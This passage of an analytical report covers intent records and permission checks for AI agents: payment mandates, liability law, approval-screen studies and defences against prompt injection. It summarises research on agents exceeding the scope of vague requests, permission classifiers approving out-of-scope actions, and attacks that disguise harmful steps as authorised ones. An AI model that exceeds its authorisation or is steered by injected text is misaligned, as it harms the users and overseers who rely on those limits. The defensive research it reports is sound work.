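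That conclusion seems too generous. If the second buyer had set a budget of $200, the $180 pair would be within it, and the rule as described would not trigger a confirmation request. Elsewhere the researchers suggest that a large budget would still lead to a request, but then the unnecessary questions would return. A budget usefully limits how much a buyer can lose to a bad choice, but it isn't evidence that the buyer wanted what was chosen.

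The rule also doesn't detect a merchant that promotes an inferior product at the lowest price, or one that bundles an unwanted accessory into a single listed item. When the rule does trigger a question, the buyer has to be available to answer and has to read it.

### What people notice on approval screens

The most relevant experiment is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026), which studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In its main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor the totals from some invoices, but nothing else. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the full invoice rows.

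Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
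| The same facts as the log screen, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last screen shows the user's restriction in their own words, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and what came before it, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. The reviewer then decides whether this breaks the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The first two screens didn't show the user's restriction, so part of the gain may come from reviewers seeing what the user had forbidden. The evidence that reorganizing the facts helped is weaker. After adjustment, reviewers using the last screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those using the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two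 screens did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They still did far better than the testers in Anthropic's data, who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, probably because half the requests here were unsafe and each person reviewed at most a dozen. The last screen also needs software that correctly works out the consequence. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations.

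Some evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallet users, who regularly approve signed records. Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 of them for *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, and three-quarters had used a wallet for more than a year. When signing, 78% checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient, but users rarely looked at the expiry time. Most (64%) mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on the contract data.

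The researchers then showed 30 people simulated requests from the wallet MetaMask. Twelve would have signed a request for unlimited spending, compared with 13 for an ordinary spending request, even though participants rated the unlimited request the riskiest of the eight, at 4.33 out of 5. Twelve would also have signed a phishing request, which participants on average rated slightly less risky than a login to the marketplace OpenSea.

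Some users who signed the unlimited request may have knowingly accepted the risk. Wallet requests are also more technical than shopping mandates. But an open mandate has an expiry time too, and its scope matters as much as its amount. People who check only the price and the shop's name could easily miss that the mandate allows 12 purchases instead of one.

Plain language seems to help. In a further experiment with 128 people, Qin and Duan compared a standard wallet screen with one that explained each request in ordinary words. People with the explanations identified risky requests more accurately and found the task less demanding.

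Clearer screens can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is close to what an intent record contains. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. A missing list of payees is this kind of defect because nothing on the screen looks broken.

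None of these four studies used a payment mandate, so we can only guess how well people would read one. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving people a shopping request, showing them draft mandates, some with caps set too high or the payee missing, and counting how many of the bad drafts they approve.

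## What a record settles in a dispute, and who uses one

Before a payment, an intent record lets a verifier refuse an action that doesn't match it. Afterwards, the record is evidence of what the buyer authorized, so even one the buyer barely read can matter when the buyer wants the money back. Both uses rely on the same test, C(R, a, h). Whoever runs it before the payment must be able to stop the payment, but anyone with the documents can run it months later.

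A record can help settle a dispute even if it failed to prevent the charge. Suppose the buyer signs a limit of $200 for the gold sneakers, the agent signs a closed mandate for $249, and a bug makes the credential provider skip the price check. The payment goes through, but the buyer can still show that the charge exceeded the signed limit. A payment token with a built-in $200 limit would have stopped the charge, but without the buyer's signature it wouldn't show who had set the limit.

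### Three disputes

AP2 requires anyone who relies on the documents in a dispute to first repeat the merchant's checks on the cart, recompute its hash, confirm that the payment mandate belongs to that cart, and match each receipt to its mandate. The mandates then count as evidence of what the user and the other parties "saw". That claim is slightly too strong for the user, because a faulty trusted surface can display one thing and sign another.

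The buyer's bank, which usually handles a card dispute first, also has to obtain the documents, but the payment companies hold only the payment mandate. Under AP2, the shopping agent or the merchant may supply the checkout mandate, which lists the goods, so the bank has to get that list from a party that may be at fault. An automatic lookup is only a suggestion for a later version. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how to resolve the dispute.

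In the $249 case, the documents show that the buyer approved at most $200 and that the agent's key signed for more. They also suggest that the credential provider made the mistake, since it had both figures and the merchant never saw the limit. AP2's dispute procedure could miss the overspend because, for the payment mandate, it refers to the payment processor's rules, which don't mention the buyer's limits. Any sensible reviewer would compare the two numbers anyway. The documents don't determine who has to pay, and they don't show why the agent signed for $249, because a stolen key, a malicious web page and a programming error all leave the same signature.

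Overspending is harder to prove. If the agent has spent $1,050 of a $1,000 budget over several months, no single mandate shows it. The buyer has to collect all the receipts, and one missing receipt could bring the documented total under the limit.

Suppose instead that the record allowed any shoes from Demo Merchant up to $200, and the agent bought a plain pair for $180. Every check succeeds, so the evidence favours the merchant. The buyer may believe that the agent drafted the record badly or that the shop's page misled it, but the mandates contain neither the conversation nor the page. *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, makes the same complaint about Visa's rules for agents, which preserve what was processed but not the reasoning behind it. The buyer would need the agent's logs, which the agent's company probably holds, and a copy of the page as it was that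 day. A buyer who signed a loose record could even be worse off than one who signed nothing, because the merchant can produce the signature.

Chargeflow contests chargebacks (reversed card payments) for merchants. Its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) places this kind of complaint between "not as described" and buyer's remorse. Card networks have a procedure for "not as described" claims, while buyer's remorse depends on the shop's returns policy. For the plain sneakers, a 30-day return would probably solve the problem faster than any dispute.

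The record helps the buyer most when the merchant is at fault. If Demo Merchant signs a checkout for the gold pair and ships a silver pair, it can't deny what it offered. Both sides agree that the buyer authorized the payment, and they dispute only what was in the box. AP2's receipts cover the checkout and the payment but not the delivery, so the buyer still needs a photograph or the returned parcel to show what arrived.

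### Is there a contract with the shop?

Whether the buyer authorized the $180 pair is two legal questions. One is whether the buyer has a contract with the shop, and the other is whether the bank may take the money.

In the United States, the first falls mainly under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. West Virginia's version of the main provision, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The drafters' commentary describes a computer that orders goods within set parameters, and it attributes those orders to the person who uses the computer. The absent buyer therefore most likely has a contract for the plain pair.

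The Act does let someone who accidentally orders 1,000 items instead of 100 from a shop's automated system cancel the order if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. But this rule covers a person's own error in dealing with the other side's program. If the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The commentary also treats a confirmation screen as a chance to correct errors, so a buyer who has approved an exact cart probably couldn't use this rule.

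Another rule could help when a verifier fails to carry out its check. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in transmission and only one follows it, the one who did can avoid the effect of any change the procedure would have caught. Suppose Demo Merchant agreed to compare hashes but didn't, and someone swapped the shoes after the buyer approved the cart. The buyer would have a good argument for cancelling, and the signed record would be the main evidence.

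### May the bank take the money?

The US law that applies to the payment depends on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and bank transfers. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. According to Chargeflow, the consumer can lose at most $50 if they report the problem within two business days, and at most $500 after that. If they don't report it within 60 days of the bank statement, their losses from later transfers are not capped.

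Sharing a card is a large exception. Under the official interpretation from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is liable for everything that person does with it, even beyond agreed limits. The liability continues until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

Suppose an agent with a $200 limit pays a thief $249 from the buyer's bank account. If the law treats the agent like the co-worker, the buyer loses $249. If it doesn't, a buyer who reports the payment the next day loses at most $50.

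Lawyers disagree about which is right. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the matter "largely settled" between users and their banks, with the user responsible whether the third party is human or AI. Chargeflow considers it open whether an AI agent counts as a person under the rule, and found no CFPB guidance on agents as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns that consumers may have to bear their agents' mistakes. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns instead that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk".

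Goodwin's reading fits an agent that knows the user's card number. It fits less well if the agent gets only a token, which the credential provider issues after checking signed limits, because then the buyer has never handed over anything that should work for $249. Goodwin also makes an exception for an institution that breached its own security procedures, and skipping the price check could well count as such a breach. A signed limit would then matter a great deal in the dispute, even though it failed to stop the payment. The institution at fault might not be a bank. Under the CFPB's published answers on Regulation E, the regulation's duties also apply to any company that issues an access device, such as a card or code, and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. This may include some wallet companies.

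None of this helps the buyer of the plain $180 pair. The agent stayed within its authority and the buyer received shoes, so the transfer is very unlikely to count as unauthorized.

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the consumer's loss from unauthorized payments at $50, but a payment counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Someone has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct leads others to believe they are authorized. AP2's privacy rules could hurt the cardholder here, because they hide the price limit from the merchant, who can then argue that it saw a valid signature and had no reason to doubt the agent.

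US regulators have said little about agents so far. Chargeflow reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson argued in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on agents. Ferguson also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, and said audit trails show what really happened. The same month, Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, named liability as one of the unsolved problems. Both men were speaking at public appearances, and their remarks don't bind anyone.

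### The European rules

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs these disputes. A payment is authorized if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the payer denies consenting, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. These rules are friendlier to consumers than the American rules on shared cards. But a buyer who signed a limit of $200 for any shoes did consent in the agreed form, so the plain pair again looks authorized.

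A European refund rule written for cases such as car rental also suits open mandates well. If the payer authorizes a card payment without specifying the exact amount, and the merchant charges more than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks. The user who wanted a camera for $50 but signed a maximum of $80 might claim a refund under this rule. The merchant would reply that the user could reasonably have expected to pay $80 after signing for that maximum.

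The package that will replace PSD2 still needs the European Parliament's final vote. Parliament's economic committee backed the new regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The new rules are unlikely to apply before the middle of 2028. Britain, which kept its own version of PSD2, is considering changes specifically for AI agents. The Treasury's consultation on consent and liability closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no response by mid-November.

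Payment law also doesn't cover many of the problems that arise. CERRE, a European think tank, points out that existing rules barely address how consumers, agent companies and traders should share the risk when an agent buys the wrong product. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, covers part of this. As Chargeflow describes Article 26, consumers would choose whether their agent must confirm every contract, only those that meet certain criteria (such as a price above a set amount), or none. If the agent's company had a conflict of interest, such as a commission from the shop, it would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever option the consumer had chosen.

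That last rule could have applied to the $180 pair if the shop had paid to have it recommended, but not if the shop had only misled the agent with text on its page. The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law, although CERRE had asked policymakers to settle that question. Neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

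### What the card networks require

Card networks have their own dispute rules, which often decide who pays before anyone consults a lawyer. Visa released its framework for agents on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Chargeflow describes the edition of 24 October:

- The cardholder has to consent before an agent company stores a card or acts on instructions, and the instructions need an expiry date.
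- The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set.
- Order confirmations must remain available for at least 120 days.
- The cardholder is responsible for any action the agent company takes.

An agent company that spent $249 against a $200 limit would therefore have broken Visa's rules, yet the same rules make the cardholder responsible. Visa can disqualify the company, but that doesn't return the money. The cardholder could still rely on Regulation E or Z, because a network's rule can't remove the rights they give consumers. The 120 days are also short for a year-long budget, because the first confirmations may be gone by the time the agent overspends. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has added a separate dispute procedure for agents' purchases.

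EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is working on the problem of running totals. On 1 September it published a draft framework for "Intent Services" (EMVCo, 2026), a shared layer where payment companies could register what a consumer has authorized, look it up and update its status. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries.

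One shared total would stop two card providers from each approving payments against a separate count. It would also give a bank one place to check during a dispute, before or after the money moves. However, a central service would hold a lot of information about what people have asked their agents to buy, which AP2 tries to keep from the payment companies. Every participant would also depend on the service being available and up to date.

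EMVCo stopped taking comments on its draft on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it. *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (Digital Transactions, 2026) quotes Eric Grover, a payments consultant, who called reaching consensus among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political".

Companies are moving their signed formats to the FIDO Alliance. Google gave it AP2 in April 2026, and Chargeflow reports that Mastercard is contributing Verifiable Intent. EMVCo says it is working with FIDO and presents its own framework as a complement to formats like Mastercard's. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a signature proves what the buyer approved, while a shared service can track what has happened since.

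### Who uses one

Payment companies often announce programmes, trials and live services in similar language, so the table separates them. Chargeflow and Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, collected most of the figures from the companies' own statements. The entry on Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, comes from PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).

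| Reported | Project | Stage | Published scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Visa's trials with partners | Pilot | Hundreds of purchases |
| July 2026 | Visa in Europe | Live transactions | More than 30 issuers and merchants |
| September 2026 | Common framework from Ant, Visa and Mastercard for identifying agents | Announcement | None |
| September 2026 | EMVCo's Intent Services | Draft | None |
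| October 2026 | Mastercard's Agent Pay in Europe | Enabled | All of Mastercard's European issuers |
| October 2026 | Meta's Muse agent | Live | Purchases average over $200 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet | Limited launch | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro |

Only one figure in the table counts purchases, and it is the oldest. A bank that has enabled Agent Pay may not have processed any payments with it. Danske Bank and Mastercard were still announcing Denmark's first payment made entirely by an agent. In Visa's Agentic Ready programme, banks test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants under controlled conditions, so a "live" transaction may be part of a test.

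Muse probably accounts for far more purchases. Meta said that shopping was Muse's most common use and that 10 million people in the US had downloaded it within 40 days. But neither claim shows how many people bought anything or whether a verifier compared their purchases with a record.

ChatGPT Wallet is the clearest public example of an intent record in a consumer product. OpenAI announced it on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves them with a check such as a fingerprint. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), this creates a record of what the user authorized, and the card network then provides a substitute card number for the payment. The agent never gets the real card details, and the user keeps the card's existing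 protections for eligible disputes with the shop.

This works much like a closed mandate. But OpenAI supplies both the agent and the wallet, so the record will be stronger evidence in a dispute if a bank can verify it without having to trust OpenAI. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), but Chargeflow found no date for this. Plans in this area change quickly. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

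Starting with exact approvals also suits what customers say they want. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

AP2 appears to be further behind. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to examine in August 2026. That is probably still true, since Chargeflow's guide described AP2 in November as a specification in development. Banks and courts may therefore have to settle the first disputes over agents' purchases using order confirmations and company logs, without a mandate that the buyer signed.

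## Open-ended tasks: how far a record fixed in advance can reach

A purchase is fairly easy to describe in advance because the record needs little more than an item, a shop, a price and a deadline. Suppose instead that a developer tells a programming agent, "Upgrade our payment library and clear out the old test jobs." (The library is third-party code for handling card payments.) The agent will read documentation, edit files, run tests and deal with whatever goes wrong, and nobody can list all of that beforehand.

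### Two errors and the trade between them

As before, let M be the set of things the record allows and W the set the user would be happy with. In a long task, the members of both sets are whole courses of action, because the order of actions matters. For example, the user may be happy for the agent to delete a file only after backing it up. The verifier wrongly blocks a course of action that is in W but not in M, and wrongly permits one that is in M but not in W. Loosening the record enlarges M, so wrongful blocks can only decrease and wrongful permissions can only increase.

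In this invented example, the agent proposes 100 separate actions during the day, and the developer would endorse 80 of them. Each wrongful block wastes 10 minutes of the developer's time. The last three columns show the total time lost, in minutes, depending on how long an unwanted action takes to repair.

| What the record allows | Wanted actions blocked | Unwanted actions allowed | Repair takes 10 min | 30 min | 100 min |
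| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing files in the payment folder | 30 | 1 | 310 | 330 | 400 |
| Editing any file in the project | 12 | 4 | 160 | 240 | 520 |
| The same, plus installing software | 4 | 9 | 130 | 310 | 940 |
| Any command | 0 | 20 | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |

If repairs take 10 minutes, the developer should let the agent install software. If they take 100 minutes, the tightest record wastes the least time overall, even though it blocks 30 useful actions.

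A more precise record can reduce both errors at once. By writing "Delete only jobs that I started", the developer might allow deletions that a cautious record would have ruled out, without exposing anyone else's jobs. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only after the user has written down everything they can state precisely.

Wrongful blocks are also more likely in long tasks. If the record has a 98% chance of covering each necessary step, independently of the others, it will cover every step of a 5-step task about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but every step of a 40-step task only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

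### Why the record misses

A record can fail to match what the developer wants for three quite different reasons:

| Cause | What happens during the upgrade | What the developer could have written at 9 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request is ambiguous | The company's computers hold 12 old test jobs, and colleagues started seven of them | "Only my own jobs" |
| A step depends on what the agent will read | According to the upgrade guide, the customer database needs a new column | A rule, such as "follow the supplier's guide, but ask before changing customer data" |
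| Nobody foresaw an event | At 3 p.m. the supplier withdraws the new version because of a security flaw | Little beyond "if anything strange happens, stop" |

The developer knew at 9 a.m. whose jobs to delete but didn't say. With the database, they could have given a rule but not the answer, because nobody had read the guide. When the supplier withdraws the new version, the developer doesn't yet have a view on what to do, so W is unsettled and more careful drafting in the morning wouldn't have captured it.

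### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A company that hires a builder would ideally sign a complete contract, which settles what each side must do in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Presumably neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

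They list several reasons for such gaps. People can't think of everything, and working out and writing down more terms takes effort. A court also can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't verify. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about the reward functions that designers use to train AI systems, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. The argument fits intent records at least as well, since a verifier is even more limited than a court and can act only on what code can measure.

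The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied who decides when a contract has a gap. In their models from around 1990, both sides can see what has happened but can't prove it to a court, so they have to renegotiate. Whoever owns the assets is then in the stronger position, because the owner decides how to use them in situations the contract doesn't cover. With intent records, the user keeps control of the gaps if the verifier refuses anything the record leaves out. But if a payment record with no list of payees lets the agent pay anyone, the agent decides whom to pay.

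The analogy is weaker on motives. A builder has their own interests, so a contract works largely through pay and penalties, which don't motivate an agent. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe, an AI system in principle has only the goals its designers give it, although a conflict can still arise if the stated goal differs from the intended one. Prompt injection has no close parallel either. It is as if any passer-by could give the builder orders that the builder couldn't tell apart from the client's.

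Courts also fill gaps in contracts with custom and common sense, so they wouldn't make the buyer pay for rotten peas. A verifier that checked only the weight and the date would accept them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on shared norms. That could make an agent behave better within its record. But a verifier that filled gaps this way would be exercising judgement, and the check is reliable because the verifier is simple deterministic code.

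Renegotiation, on the other hand, is easier with an agent than with a builder, because it needs no lawyers and the agent won't hold out for more money. It mainly takes up the user's attention.

### When the request is ambiguous

AmPermBench is a set of 128 requests for routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests are deliberately vague about which items the agent may touch, but each has a reference answer that specifies them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier has no approved record, so it has to infer one from the request.

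The classifier failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the reference answer. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on real traffic, where requests are usually less ambiguous. Part of the problem was that the classifier never examined file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it examined, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

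In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated whether permission-checking errors came from the checkers or the requests. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 requests. The three checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of authorized ones.

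Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked for the deletion of old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the "auth" component. They showed the checkers the same actions again:

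| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the added sentence | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With the added sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both errors fell, as one would expect when a record becomes more precise rather than just tighter or looser. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't have this effect. In Claude Code, the stronger model approved fewer bad actions, but only because it refused to complete its review, which Claude Code treats as a block.

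More information alone didn't help either. In a common test across several models, the checkers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with the standard information and 59% when they could also see what the agent's tools had returned and who owned each item. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if there is a rule about colleagues' files. With the added sentence, the miss rate fell to 9%, and the extra information reduced it further, to 1%.

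The agents also behaved better with the added sentences, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 complete runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

This is good evidence for stating limits explicitly, but it shows the best case. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the reference answers, so nothing was missing, and they didn't test incomplete or incorrect sentences. A real developer would have to think of "only my own" without help. The environment, owner and component are also simple enough for ordinary code to compare, which would avoid another failure the researchers found. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged them reversible or limited in effect.

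Agents don't reliably stop when a request is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests on 69 families of software tasks, in which the environment and the safe action stayed the same while the wording became vaguer. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents went out of scope on at most 3% of requests that named the item directly, but on 31% to 75% of requests that gave a range of tickets and left out the word "my".

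### When the task changes on the way

Even a clear request can't specify a step that depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test this, with 60 shopping, programming and household tasks that average 7.1 steps, about twice the AgentDojo average. Every task requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in first.

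CaMeL can't add the login step to its finished program, which is why it completed none of these tasks. Defences that adjust along the way did somewhat better. The table gives results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL: a complete program, written first | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter: a set of tools, chosen first | 8.3% | 4.2% |
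| Progent: permissions that a model updates | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT: an initial plan, with a model that can allow departures | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Tool Filter tended to remove tools that looked irrelevant at the start but turned out to be necessary. Progent's mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did best of these defences, keeping more than half of the unprotected agent's success rate, but that is still a large drop.

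GPT-4o is an old model, although Li and colleagues report that the defences also performed poorly with newer ones. More importantly, they told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. The figures therefore measure how well these defences work without user input, and a deployed system could complete more tasks by asking questions.

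Plans become more complicated when the agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, because they have to allow for cookie banners, login pages and windows in unexpected places. Foerster and colleagues found that such plans averaged 213 lines of code, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, five calls and four branches. Few users would read 213 lines of code before approving them.

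Two studies from October 2026 measured how many fewer tasks agents complete in this setting. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports that an unprotected agent completed 58.3% of 36 ordinary computer tasks, while an agent with a plan written upfront completed 8.3%. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop with COBRA, a system that attaches limits to each branch of the plan. On 361 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% by itself and 38.8% under COBRA. The tasks and systems differ too much for a direct comparison, and five attempts may be unrealistic when an action can't be undone.

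The change in Sonnet 5's success rate varied a lot between programs. On spreadsheet tasks, the rate fell from 74% to 30%. In VS Code, a code editor, it rose from 61% to 78% (from 14 to 18 of 23 tasks). The VS Code result is mildly encouraging for the library upgrade, but these tasks were short, with at most 20 steps per attempt.

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested the limits that the planning model wrote. For 30 cases, they decided in advance what the limits should allow, and the model got 28 right. In the other two, one set of limits was too strict and the other too loose.

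### When strangers' text has to decide

Narisetty and colleagues argue that the deepest open problem is tasks in which the agent must act on untrusted content. Their example is a request to read an e-mail and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Most of the defences keep outside text away from the agent's decisions, but here the user wants the e-mail to affect the decision. Current systems ask the user to endorse the action, but an attacker can mislead the user, and the requests for endorsement are tiring. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured.

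Seip and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to confirm a value independently before the agent uses it. Suppose the user wants a package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor:

1. Part of the system that hasn't seen the name works out what to expect, using only trusted sources such as the user's request, the planning model's own knowledge or an approved website.
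2. A separate model with no tools reads the post and extracts the name.
3. Ordinary code compares the name with the expectation. If they match, the agent may use it.

An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't get a name they chose accepted unless it already fits the expectation. In a test on 65 tasks that mixed harmful instructions with useful ones, the unprotected agent completed 95.4% of the tasks, but 46.2% of the attacks succeeded at least once in three runs. The upfront plan prevented every attack, and the agent completed 18.5% of the tasks. The system with independent confirmation also prevented every attack, and the agent completed 86.2%.

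It completed 30.6% of the ordinary computer tasks, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent. With another model, it also used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching. And some content can't be checked against another source. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's page may be the only place that describes the laptop. The supplier's guide may be the only source for the new database column. The developer can decide at 9 a.m. to trust that guide, but then anyone who can edit it can influence the upgrade.

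### Amending the record midway

The obvious way to handle a gap is to fill it when it appears. For example, if the agent finds that the database needs a new column, it requests permission. The developer approves the addition on a trusted surface, and the verifier switches to the new record. The agent's history has to carry over, because otherwise every amendment would reset its budgets.

This keeps the user in charge, but the amended record is more exposed to manipulation than the original. The original could be based on the developer's request alone. By the time the agent asks for more permission, it has read a lot of outside text, and an attacker may have written the reason it gives for needing it.

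Amendments can also accumulate, and if each one only adds permissions, by evening the agent is allowed to do everything anyone approved for any part of the day's work. COBRA avoids this by withdrawing a branch's permissions when the agent leaves that branch. In ten tests of this feature by Zingrillo and colleagues, every attack succeeded with it switched off and none with it on. COBRA wrongly blocked actions in only four of 138 runs without an attack, though three of the four came from these same tests.

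A model could approve the amendments instead, as in Progent. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by disguising a harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized. With Progent, the success rate of ordinary attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time.

That is only weak evidence of safety. The test used a small model and one handwritten attack, and the disguise may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Even if the model always chose well, the amended record would no longer show what the user had approved.

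### Approving in stages

The developer can plan to approve several records during the day instead of waiting for gaps. The agent may only read until 10 a.m. It then proposes a plan that takes account of the upgrade guide, and the developer approves edits to an isolated copy of the project. In the afternoon, the developer reviews the finished changes and approves exactly those for release.

Dividing the day's work among several records doesn't improve coverage by itself. With a 98% chance of covering each step, four records of ten steps each still cover all 40 steps only 45% of the time. The improvement comes from what the agent learns between approvals. If that raises the chance to 99.5% per step, the records cover all 40 steps 82% of the time.

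With staged approval, the developer has to be available for each approval, and the agent may sit idle while it waits. But people review a few substantial plans, and they may do this more carefully than they review single commands. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests this.

Approval fatigue is a good reason to keep the number of stages small, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Many users also avoid approval questions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approve some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough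 to allow almost anything.

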